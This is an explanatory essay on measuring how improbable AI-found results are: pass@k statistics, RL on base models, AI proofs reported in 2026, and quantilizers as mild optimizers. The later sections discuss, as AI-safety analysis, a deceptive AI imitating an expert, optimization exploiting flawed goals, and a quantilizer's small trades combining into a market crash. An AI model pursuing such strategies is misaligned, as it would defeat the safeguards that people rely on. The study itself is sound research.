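The successor, AlphaProof Nexus, combines both approaches. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs and revises them in response to Lean's error messages, an evolutionary process selects among proof outlines, and the older AlphaProof works on individual subgoals. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A basic agent that alternated between a language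 model and Lean solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

*Formal Conjectures* compared several systems on its 100 test statements.

| System | Method | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One attempt, no tools | 22.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | One attempt, no tools | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | One attempt, no tools | 38.6% |
| AlphaProof | Tree search, 16,000 simulations | 48.7% |
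| GPT 5.6 Luna | Repeated attempts with Lean | 62.0% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Agent with Lean and AlphaProof | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repeated attempts with Lean | 68.0% |

Access to Lean more than doubled GPT 5.6 Luna's success rate, a much larger gain than AlphaProof got from 16 times as much search. The agents' results come from single runs, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. A second set contains 100 statements, all open conjectures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in the first runs, which had modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, 13 of them with formal proofs.

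On PutnamBench, a better policy has usually been worth more than extra samples. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists results on its 672 problems as of January 2026, including these:

| System | Search budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | Up to $1,400 (average $68) | 668 |
| Aleph Prover | Up to $400 (average $54) | 637 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on one H20 chip | 581 |
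| Aleph Prover | Up to $100 (average $23) | 500 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 attempts | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 47 |
| GPT-5 | One attempt with 10 tool calls | 28 |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 3,200 attempts | 8 |

GPT-5 solved more problems in one attempt than the Self-play Theorem Prover did in 3,200. Larger budgets still helped the stronger systems. Aleph Prover solved 137 more problems when its spending limit rose from $100 to $400, and Seed-Prover 1.5's success rate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its computation. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that budgets in dollars, chip-days and attempts cannot be converted into a common number of samples, so the table does not show how many bits of search each system used.

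Some researchers are still developing small tree-search provers. Kripner and Straka's network has a billion parameters and solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a test set of competition and undergraduate problems, with 16 attempts of 512 simulations each. It used less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation. Large language models now solve nearly all of these problems, and Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search could compete with equal computation. *Reap* (2026) runs much longer searches, of 8,192 simulations each. Its 32 attempts at each of MiniF2F's 244 test problems take about three hours on 32 graphics chips, or about 24 chip-minutes per problem.

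Most of these systems carry information from one attempt to the next without retraining. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, reuses error messages and successful outlines. *From Solvers to Research* mentions Kimina as another prover that has used test-time reinforcement learning.

*h1* (2026) gives unusually direct figures for how often an agent succeeds on research problems. On six Erdős problems, single attempts succeeded 72% of the time on average for the full version of AlphaProof Nexus and 69% for h1. At 72%, a proof takes only about half a bit of selection if the whole agent counts as the policy. But each attempt includes a long search, and the language model inside the agent might almost never write the same proof in one pass.

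## Language models: measuring how rare a correct answer was

Researchers can directly measure how rare a language model's correct answers are when a program can check them. They give the model the same problem thousands of times, each time from scratch, and count the correct answers. There is no such count for the best results from FunSearch and AlphaProof, because the prompts or the weights changed during the search. Nobody has published one for the most famous theorems AI proved in 2026.

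### pass@k

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Then pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers usually report the average over a set of problems. The measure counts a success whenever any sample is correct, so it describes best-of-n with a perfect evaluator.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

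1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Any such group consists of k independent draws, so the expected value of this share is exactly (1 − p)ᵏ, which makes the estimate unbiased. The obvious shortcut is to use c/n in place of p in the first formula, but it gives results that are too low on average.

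For example, suppose 3 of 200 samples are correct. The estimate of pass@100 is

1 − (100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 87.7%,

while the shortcut gives 77.9%. The success rate for a single attempt is about 1.5%, so a correct answer takes about 6.1 bits of selection. Three successes are not many, though. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, or from 8.3 bits down to 4.5.

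This method measures the probability of getting any correct answer, not the far smaller probability of one exact text. A 2,000-token text whose tokens each have a typical probability of 80% has an improbability of about 644 bits, whether its answer is right or wrong.

### What zero successes can show

If all k attempts fail, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate p may be higher. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/k.

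| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Bits of selection, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.5 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 11.7 |

It would take about 30,000 failures to show that a correct answer was as rare as move 37 was under AlphaGo's model of human play.

No number of failures can show that a model has zero probability of answering correctly. The probability normally isn't zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any sequence of tokens leading to the correct answer has a non-zero probability under any language model. (Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens, like FunSearch's, make some texts impossible.) Saying that a problem is beyond a model's reach therefore requires a probability threshold. *MInTRL* (2026) defines a policy's ε-support as the correct outputs that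 it produces with a probability above a small number ε. An experiment with k samples can only detect solutions with a probability of roughly 1/k or higher.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

Brown and colleagues applied this kind of measurement on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem. These are some of their results:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
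|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

The last row probably exaggerates what the model could do. Pythia-160M is a tiny model and many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so lucky guesses may explain much of the 57%. The same problem affects AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use as a test. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Programs written for coding contests have to pass a set of tests, which is much harder to do by luck. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

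For a single problem, the chance of having no correct answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. Brown and colleagues found that the average of this chance over a whole set of problems often fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law. This happens when the problems' success rates span many orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase in samples makes a correct answer likely on a harder group of problems.

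Finding a correct answer is only useful if someone can recognize it. For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues either took the most common answer or used a learned reward model to select one. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples, although the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing.

### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

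Since 2024, developers have trained language models heavily with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve problems its base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

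In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. If every attempt fails, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 attempts per group, a solution with a 5% probability appears in 56% of groups. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in 0.16% of groups, so if training returned to the problem ten times, the chance of the solution appearing at least once would be 1.6%.

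Experiments support this account. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learns a new action only after the action has succeeded in a certain number of groups. The researchers could calculate that number before training, and it held across learning rates, model sizes and variants of GRPO. When Miłosz and colleagues retrained Leela's chess network without search, it similarly learned none of the correct moves that it had originally rated below 5%.

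#### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts was large. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

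The curves can cross if, for example, a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, while the trained model always solves eight and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 80% to 5%. With 100 attempts, it still scores 80%, but the base model scores 99%.

Yue and colleagues also recorded which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts each, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved four, the trained model alone solved none, and both missed seven. This is weak evidence that the base model was more capable, because all four differences would have favoured it one time in 16 even if the two models had been equally capable. Their results on 500 problems from MATH, with 128 attempts each, are stronger evidence. The base model alone solved 18, though the trained model solved five that the base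 model missed. A split at least that lopsided in the base model's favour would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

The study found that the base model already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on text from a stronger model, did add new ways of reasoning.

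Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) named these categories in *The Invisible Leash*. A solution is preserved if both models solve the problem, lost to shrinkage if only the base model does, and gained through expansion if only the trained model does. Shrinkage generally outweighed expansion in their tests. They also found that training sometimes made a model less certain about each token but its final answers less varied, so text that looks more exploratory does not necessarily lead to more solutions. The classification depends on how many attempts each model gets. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), for example, applies the same categories with up to 256 attempts, which would usually miss a solution that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt.

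A more recent result in the same direction is less convincing than it looks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and treats this as evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. Those pass@64 scores correspond to solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, as AIME does, the drop is one problem.

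#### Problems that the base model never solved

ProRL, published by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA in 2025, is the best-known evidence for the other side. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and included puzzles it had failed however many attempts it made. Training used a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes without limiting how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

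Fang Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model and found some expansion, though shrinkage was more common. The two findings are compatible, because a model can gain some very improbable solutions while losing others.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the success rate p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, which aims to maximize log p instead. The slope of log p is 1/p, so raising the success rate by a given amount counts 1,000 times as much on a problem with p = 0.001 as on one the model always solves. After 1,000 training steps from Qwen3-4B-Base, the MaxRL model solved every problem that the base model or a GRPO-trained model had solved, plus three that neither had. Both of those models also assigned low probability to the text of the new solutions. This is useful evidence that correct answers were rare, but there could still be a different, more probable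 solution to the same problem.

*KARL* (2026) reports on agents trained from GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts scored higher on average than the best of 16 from the base model. This is a large improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve a problem. If its success rate on a problem is 5%, it will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Another 16 attempts by the same model, with no further training, would then include at least one success 56% of the time, and the problem would seem to have moved from unsolved to solved.

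Theory suggests a way to reconcile these findings. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses how the number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs depends on the base model's probability of a correct answer. The number stays manageable if that probability shrinks only polynomially as answers get longer. If the probability shrinks faster, the paper finds that the number can grow exponentially with length. Rewarding correct steps instead of only correct final answers can avoid this, since each step may be fairly probable even when the whole answer is not. *MInTRL* instead makes a few corrections to the model's own attempts. This adds correct answers that the model would rarely have produced but that are close enough to its usual output for it to learn from. Attempts written entirely by another model are mostly too different from that output.

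Most of the evidence fits the view that reinforcement learning cannot use a solution until the model samples it, but training on other problems can first make that solution more probable. Suppose a solution has a probability of one in a million, and practice on easier puzzles of the same kind raises it to 1 in 1,000. With GRPO in groups of 16, the solution will then appear in about one of every 63 groups. AlphaProof did something similar when it trained on variations of one Olympiad problem. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow, since a base model can fail to find a solution in 1,000 attempts but find it many times in a billion.

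### The theorems of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results. Several more famous problems were solved over the next two months. The accounts of four major results differ greatly in how much detail they give about the effort involved.

| Result | Time reported | Agents or attempts reported | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November | None | An expert chose the approach and worked with Claude throughout |
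| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Complete proof during the third day of a run | Several instances of one model | A startup built the system and set up the run |
| Invariant subspace problem | None | None | Researchers read and confirmed the proof and improved its presentation |
| Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, one case | None | A multi-agent system | One outside mathematician collaborated |

#### The Riemann hypothesis

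The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude on 20 November.

Alpöge guided much of the work. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes choosing to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and finding the right analogous situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied much of what followed. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts this long, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

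The proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. His method builds a function that equals zero many times over at each point of interest, then limits the number of points by limiting the function's zeros. This repetition, called multiplicity, is hard to imitate with whole numbers because it relies on something like differentiation. Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over primes up to X should have about √X links, or 100,000 when X is ten billion.

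Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, but also wrote, "And yet, what else could it be?" The model may have been very unlikely to suggest the idea after reading only the problem statement, but quite likely to suggest it after weeks of working towards it with Alpöge.

Most of the surrounding mathematics already existed. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components, which use established tools such as Galois representations. The proof therefore seems to combine mostly familiar parts in a surprising way, with at least one step that surprised an expert.

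It also built on another AI result, a proof in OpenAI's October release that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Alpöge recognized the argument as a version of Stepanov's without multiplicity. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians had tried for decades to prove this result, yet within weeks an undergraduate using AI had reduced the proof to three pages. The finished argument is short and uses classical tools, so the difficulty was in finding the idea.

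The length of a first proof is also a poor guide to how rare a proof is. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills about 17 million lines of Lean. A version posted five days later has 76,000.

*Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post by the number theorist Persiflage (2026), compares the discovery to finding a book in the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that contains every possible book. Persiflage doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success to attribute to skill with AI systems and how much to better models and more computing power. Almost every book in that library is nonsense, so the analogy leaves out how strongly Claude's training and Alpöge's direction narrowed the search.

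#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It says that if the value varies appreciably, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it, however many inputs there are. If true, the conjecture would imply that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most inputs in the number of times they must read the input.

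*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes a proof found by PSI's research system, which ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof, accepted by Lean, during the third day. PSI then directed the system to related open problems, and the system improved the original result twice while working on them.

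The proof uses ideas from several earlier mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read it, found that it extends several existing lines of work, and wrote that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks that humans would very likely have found a proof given some more years. These reactions suggest that the proof combines known ideas in a difficult way, though people's surprise doesn't measure how probable the proof was for the model.

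Aaronson does not know how much PSI's system added to the model. Finding out would require running the same model in a simple loop with Lean, at the same cost.

#### The invariant subspace problem and the Cohen–Lenstra case

The invariant subspace problem is the question of whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the subspace containing only zero. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the formal proof, and three proof checkers accepted it.

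Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators of this kind decades earlier on Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert space. Looking for a counterexample was therefore an established strategy, although their constructions did not carry over to Hilbert space. The main argument takes only five pages, but without a record of failed attempts we cannot infer from its length how long the search was.

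The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in number systems. For each odd prime ℓ, it predicts the average number of elements that give the identity when combined with themselves ℓ times. For the number systems called imaginary quadratic fields, this average should be exactly 2. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971, and Google DeepMind has now proved the case ℓ = 5.

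*DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the result and a companion paper fill 261 pages. DeepMind's multi-agent system Cogentic generated the arguments, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano worked with the company on the papers. Cogentic could have used five agents or 5,000, and nothing published so far establishes the number.

#### A proof that looked alien

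Some AI proofs look unfamiliar to experts. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, gave her first impressions in messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof introduces a new and bizarre code (a way of representing information) with a recursive construction, and called it "some alien craziness". She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

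This is the closest parallel to the commentators' reaction to move 37. DeepMind could look up the probability that its model of human play gave that move, but no such figure exists for the strange code. A model that has learned from its own successful proofs might produce such constructions quite often, just as KataGo now proposes move 37 a quarter of the time.

### What the reported effort can show

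None of these accounts gives the model's own probability for the argument it found. Mowshowitz reports that Claude, when asked, gave a 0.05% chance that this level of effort would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. That figure was a forecast about events in the world, and apparently a poor one. It was not a sampling rate, which at 0.05% would be 11 bits.

The most detailed record of effort comes from an earlier and smaller result. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and repeatedly told it to keep going. Claude found a stronger result about the zeros of the zeta function than any known before, though not a proof of the hypothesis. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, reports that the run used 60 sub-agents and 31 million output tokens, and that about 650 approaches failed before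 one worked.

If those approaches had been independent draws, one success in about 650 would suggest roughly 9.3 bits of selection. But they were probably not independent, since the agents could learn from earlier failures. Anthropic also calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request, so the run would have counted as a success if it had found any of several interesting theorems. The probability of finding this particular one may have been much lower.

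The figures limit how much blind sampling could have contributed. Even if each of the 31 million tokens had been a complete, independent attempt, sampling would account for only about 25 bits of improbability. If the successful argument was much less probable than 1 in 31 million under the original prompt, most of the difference must have come from feedback during the search.

A short run can show that a result was not very improbable for the whole system. If PSI's three-day run was its only attempt at the conjecture, then one success in one attempt implies, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 5%, which corresponds to an improbability of at most 4.3 bits. But this treats the whole agent, including its internal search, as the policy. It also assumes the problem was chosen before anyone knew the outcome. If the same system had tried 50 comparable problems and solved only this one,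 a better estimate of its success rate would be about 2%.

Any of these theorems could have taken more search than was reported, because failed attempts may have gone unpublished. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, and assumed that the company had tried it. If it had, OpenAI did some of the search behind the eventual proof, which came from another company. The amount of search is also unclear for the results OpenAI got from single prompts, because one prompt can start a very long search and the published results do not show how many prompts failed.

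The companies could measure much of this with the records they already have. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic could return Claude to the point in the conversation just before it suggested √X theta lifts, sample 10,000 continuations and count how many contain an equivalent idea. This would show how improbable the step was in context. Anthropic could then repeat the test with only the problem statement and the literature available before October, and compare the two counts to see how much Alpöge's guidance and the earlier discoveries had raised the probability. The second count might well be zero, which would establish only that the idea took at least 11.7 bits.

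## How far a mild optimizer could have reached

A quantilizer with human play as its base distribution and q set to 0.01 would have played move 37 only about 1 time in 100, even if its evaluator ranked the move first. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters. Some think the most valuable things a powerful AI could do are at least as rare as move 37 under any distribution people have reason to trust. Others think an AI can achieve a lot by repeatedly making modest improvements to its policy and training them in. The cases partly support both views, and which one they favor depends largely on the choice of base distribution.

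### The argument that mild optimizers fall short

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page from a website about AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps working because it can always raise the probability that at least one car is pink, for example from 0.999 to 0.9999. The page describes the quantilizer as a step towards mildness, but probably not exactly what people want. Its policies might fall short "if long-run good outcomes are very improbable given status quo".

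Because of its guarantee, a quantilizer behaves as if an adversary could attach great harm to any outcome that the base distribution makes very improbable. It therefore avoids steering the future towards any single such outcome, however good it looks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, holds a stronger version of this view. He argues that once many groups can build dangerous AI, someone will have to do something drastic to prevent a catastrophe, and he knows of nothing people could do today that would be enough. If he is right, any plan that works is very rare under a distribution of ordinary human behaviour.

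Taylor's supporters accepted part of this from the start. MIRI wrote that agents that avoid unconventional strategies would bring fewer of the benefits of superhuman AI as well as fewer of the risks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, says that a model that imitates a good person and answers once is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. The post adds that sampling many times and keeping the best answer could produce what a biologist would write when having the best insight of their life, or what a deceptive AI would write while imitating that biologist.

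A commenter on the post objects that quantilizers were never meant to make such models safer and are instead an alternative to more dangerous designs, for tasks where a little filtering is enough.

### What a single rare result costs

Playing move 37 every time would require q = 1/10,000, which raises the limit on expected harm to 10,000 times that of human play. Designers can accept this only if ordinary behaviour is already 10,000 times safer than they require. For example, if they will tolerate one disaster in a million decisions, people acting normally must cause no more than one in 10 billion.

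The same calculation gives very different figures for other results. The last column is the smallest 1/q at which the quantilizer would certainly find the result, assuming its evaluator ranks successes first.

| Result | Base distribution | Bits of selection | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | AlphaGo's model of human play | 13.3 | 10,000 |
| Move 37 | A recent KataGo network | 2 | 4 |
| Full-size I(15,10) set | Codey with FunSearch's initial prompt | Probably at least 22 | At least 4 million |
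| 593 touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Gemini 2.5 with a minimal prompt | Probably at least 9.4 | At least 670 |
| A proof for one of six Erdős problems | The whole AlphaProof Nexus agent | About 0.5 on average | About 1.4 |

Setting q = 0.01 provides 6.6 bits. That is more than the second and fifth results require, but it would have made the first, third and fourth unlikely.

Computing power is another limit. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that building a quantilizer by sampling gains few bits for the computation it takes. Drawing four million samples is practical for short programs, but reaching 40 bits would take a trillion.

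Carey's *When to use quantilization* suggests that the method should work best where some actions are fairly common in the base distribution and much better than its average. Human chess fits this description. Jacob and colleagues' penalized search chose among moves that people often consider, and at one setting it still scored 88% against plain imitation. Carey left open whether any task important enough to change the course of AI development also fits this description.

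Rarity also depends on how long the base has to work. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture given some more years. If so, mathematicians were unlikely to find the proof in any particular week but likely to find it over decades. An AI that faithfully imitated them at high speed might have found it without selection. Carey calls the result of such imitation speed-superintelligence, as opposed to superintelligence in quality of thinking. How many of the 2026 theorems such an AI could have reached is unknown.

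### Many mild choices in a row

The quantilizer's limit applies to one decision. If an agent quantilizes at each of T steps, its probability of taking a given sequence of actions can exceed the base distribution's by a factor of 1/q at every step. Multiplying these factors gives

Q(a₁, …, a_T) ≤ γ(a₁, …, a_T) / q^T.

For 100 steps at q = 0.1, the permitted factor is 10¹⁰⁰.

An agent can reach this limit by taking only ordinary actions. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the highest-ranked action is one that people choose 10% of the time. The quantilizer always chooses it, but a person would carry out the whole sequence only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so nobody has ever followed the plan.

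Whether this is dangerous depends on where the harm comes from. If each step causes its own separate harm and doesn't affect later steps, the expected total harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. The factors multiply only when the harm depends on the combination of steps. In Taylor's stock market example, a hundred normal-looking trades might together build a position large enough to cause a crash.

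Designers can instead set one limit for the whole plan. If the total factor is limited to 10 and split equally over 100 steps, the agent must use q = 0.977 at every step, so it can discard only the lowest-ranked 2.3% of the base distribution each time.

The agent could also use its whole allowance on one step. With a total factor of 10,000, AlphaGo could have played move 37 with certainty in its second game against Lee Sedol, but it would have had to draw its other 105 moves from the model of human play without any selection. It would probably have lost even with move 37, because its strength came mostly from choosing a little better than people do on every move. In DeepMind's tests, the model of human play was about 1,370 Elo points weaker than the full program.

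This supports the view that mild steps can go far, at least in games. It also shows how pessimistic the limit on sequences is. If a player always chooses a move that people play half the time, then after 100 moves the player has produced a sequence 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as often as people would, without being dangerous. The theorem no longer offers protection when the factor is that large, but harm may still be unlikely.

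### Training improvements back into the policy

AlphaGo Zero trained its policy on the result of each search and then searched again from the better policy, so it did more than take mild steps in sequence. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) proposes using the same loop to build AI systems that are both powerful and aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want.

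In the proposal, a weak policy called A learns to predict what the whole agent will decide. To make a decision, the agent calls A many times, for example to divide a question into parts and answer each one. Christiano calls this step amplification, and its equivalent in AlphaGo Zero is the tree search. Training then teaches A to give the final answer directly, which makes the next round of calls more capable.

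Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces the training examples in such a loop, and each new policy copies its output distribution exactly. Quantilizing the first new policy with the same evaluator and q selects the top tenth of the top tenth, or the top 1% of the original distribution. Four rounds select the top 1 in 10,000, which is enough to reach move 37. Twenty-six rounds would be enough to reach a ten-move corner sequence that a random player produces once in 4 × 10²⁵ attempts.

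Each training example takes about ten draws in every round, whereas sampling from the original policy would take 10,000 draws to match the quality reached after four rounds. Iteration therefore takes far less computation, but the selection is no milder. It has the same reach and the same guarantee as a single stricter quantilizer, so after four rounds the limit on expected cost is 10,000 times the expected cost of the original base.

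Real training also copies imperfectly. A network generalizes from its examples, which can make its behaviour better or worse where nobody has searched. If it gets worse, even the factor of 10,000 may not hold. A comment under Christiano's post calls making this training step safe the hardest challenge of the approach.

Christiano argues that some ways of improving a policy also preserve its alignment, so repeating them keeps the policy aligned however far it moves from the original. Letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might be one of these. Christiano does not think tree search is: "Using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment". Another commenter gave the usual reason, that strong optimization of an imperfect goal finds the places where the goal is wrong.

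AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that repeated improvements can take a policy far from where it started, but it is almost no evidence about alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating capability from alignment. A program that wins more is also doing better at what its designers wanted, so a loss of alignment would be hard to see.

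Another advantage of Go is that each game ends with a winner determined by the rules, which ties the program's judgement to actual results even when both sides play badly. Answers to open-ended questions have no such check, and a commenter replying under Christiano's post conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason.

Yudkowsky has objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned, since the parts may not understand what the whole is doing. Christiano agrees but answers that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, which the design is meant to exclude at every stage. None of the cases tests this disagreement, because none of the systems had to preserve anything except success at its task.

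The safe version might also take too long to develop. One participant in the discussion gave it a 10% chance of taking at most five times as long as an unrestricted system, and a 60% chance of taking at most 100 times as long. These guesses are several years old. Christiano was more hopeful in 2017, when he gave perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind.

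### A stronger base or a trusted one

With KataGo's policy as the base, q = 0.25 is enough to reach move 37, and the expected harm is at most 4 times that of the base policy. But this guarantee no longer rests on trust in ordinary human behaviour.

Testing could in principle justify the missing trust in the base, and a stronger base would need far fewer trials. Suppose the designers again accept one disaster in a million decisions. With KataGo as the base and q = 0.25, they must show that KataGo causes a disaster less than once in 4 million decisions. About 12 million trials without a disaster would show this at 95% confidence. With the human base and q = 1/10,000, they would need about 30 billion.

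Running 12 million trials is easy in Go, where AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. It may be impossible for decisions that affect the world, because a failed trial could itself be the disaster. The trials also have to resemble the situations the agent will meet later. KataGo was superhuman in ordinary games but failed on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that playing strength guarantees little against an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

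A prompt can also change the base without any training. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model to write as a good and extremely capable person. This makes both excellent and harmful work more likely. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose wonderful invention happens to make pandemics easier to engineer. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, merely telling the system that a better Nikodym set existed turned a very improbable construction into an ordinary one, which confirms that a prompt can make excellent work more likely.

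Someone responding to the same post suggested feeding a model's better outputs back into its training, so that its typical output would slowly improve. The reply was that a series of small changes can lead from an average person to a very dangerous model. Each new base model would look almost as trustworthy as the one before, but after enough rounds there might be no reason left to trust the latest one.

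### Why heavy selection did little harm in these cases

AlphaGo, FunSearch and AlphaProof selected far more heavily than any quantilizer with a comfortable guarantee, and nothing terrible happened. One reason is that very little could go wrong. If the worst possible hidden cost of an action is c_max, then

E_Q[c] ≤ min(c_max, E_γ[c]/q).

For small q, the second term becomes useless, but the first, c_max, does not change. The worst Go move loses a game, and a bad construction or a failed proof wastes some computing time. When c_max is that small, designers can maximize freely and don't need a mild optimizer.

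The evaluators were also good, since the final check was the rules of Go, a short program or a proof checker. The main exception was AlphaGo's value network, which guided its play and probably caused its one loss to Lee.

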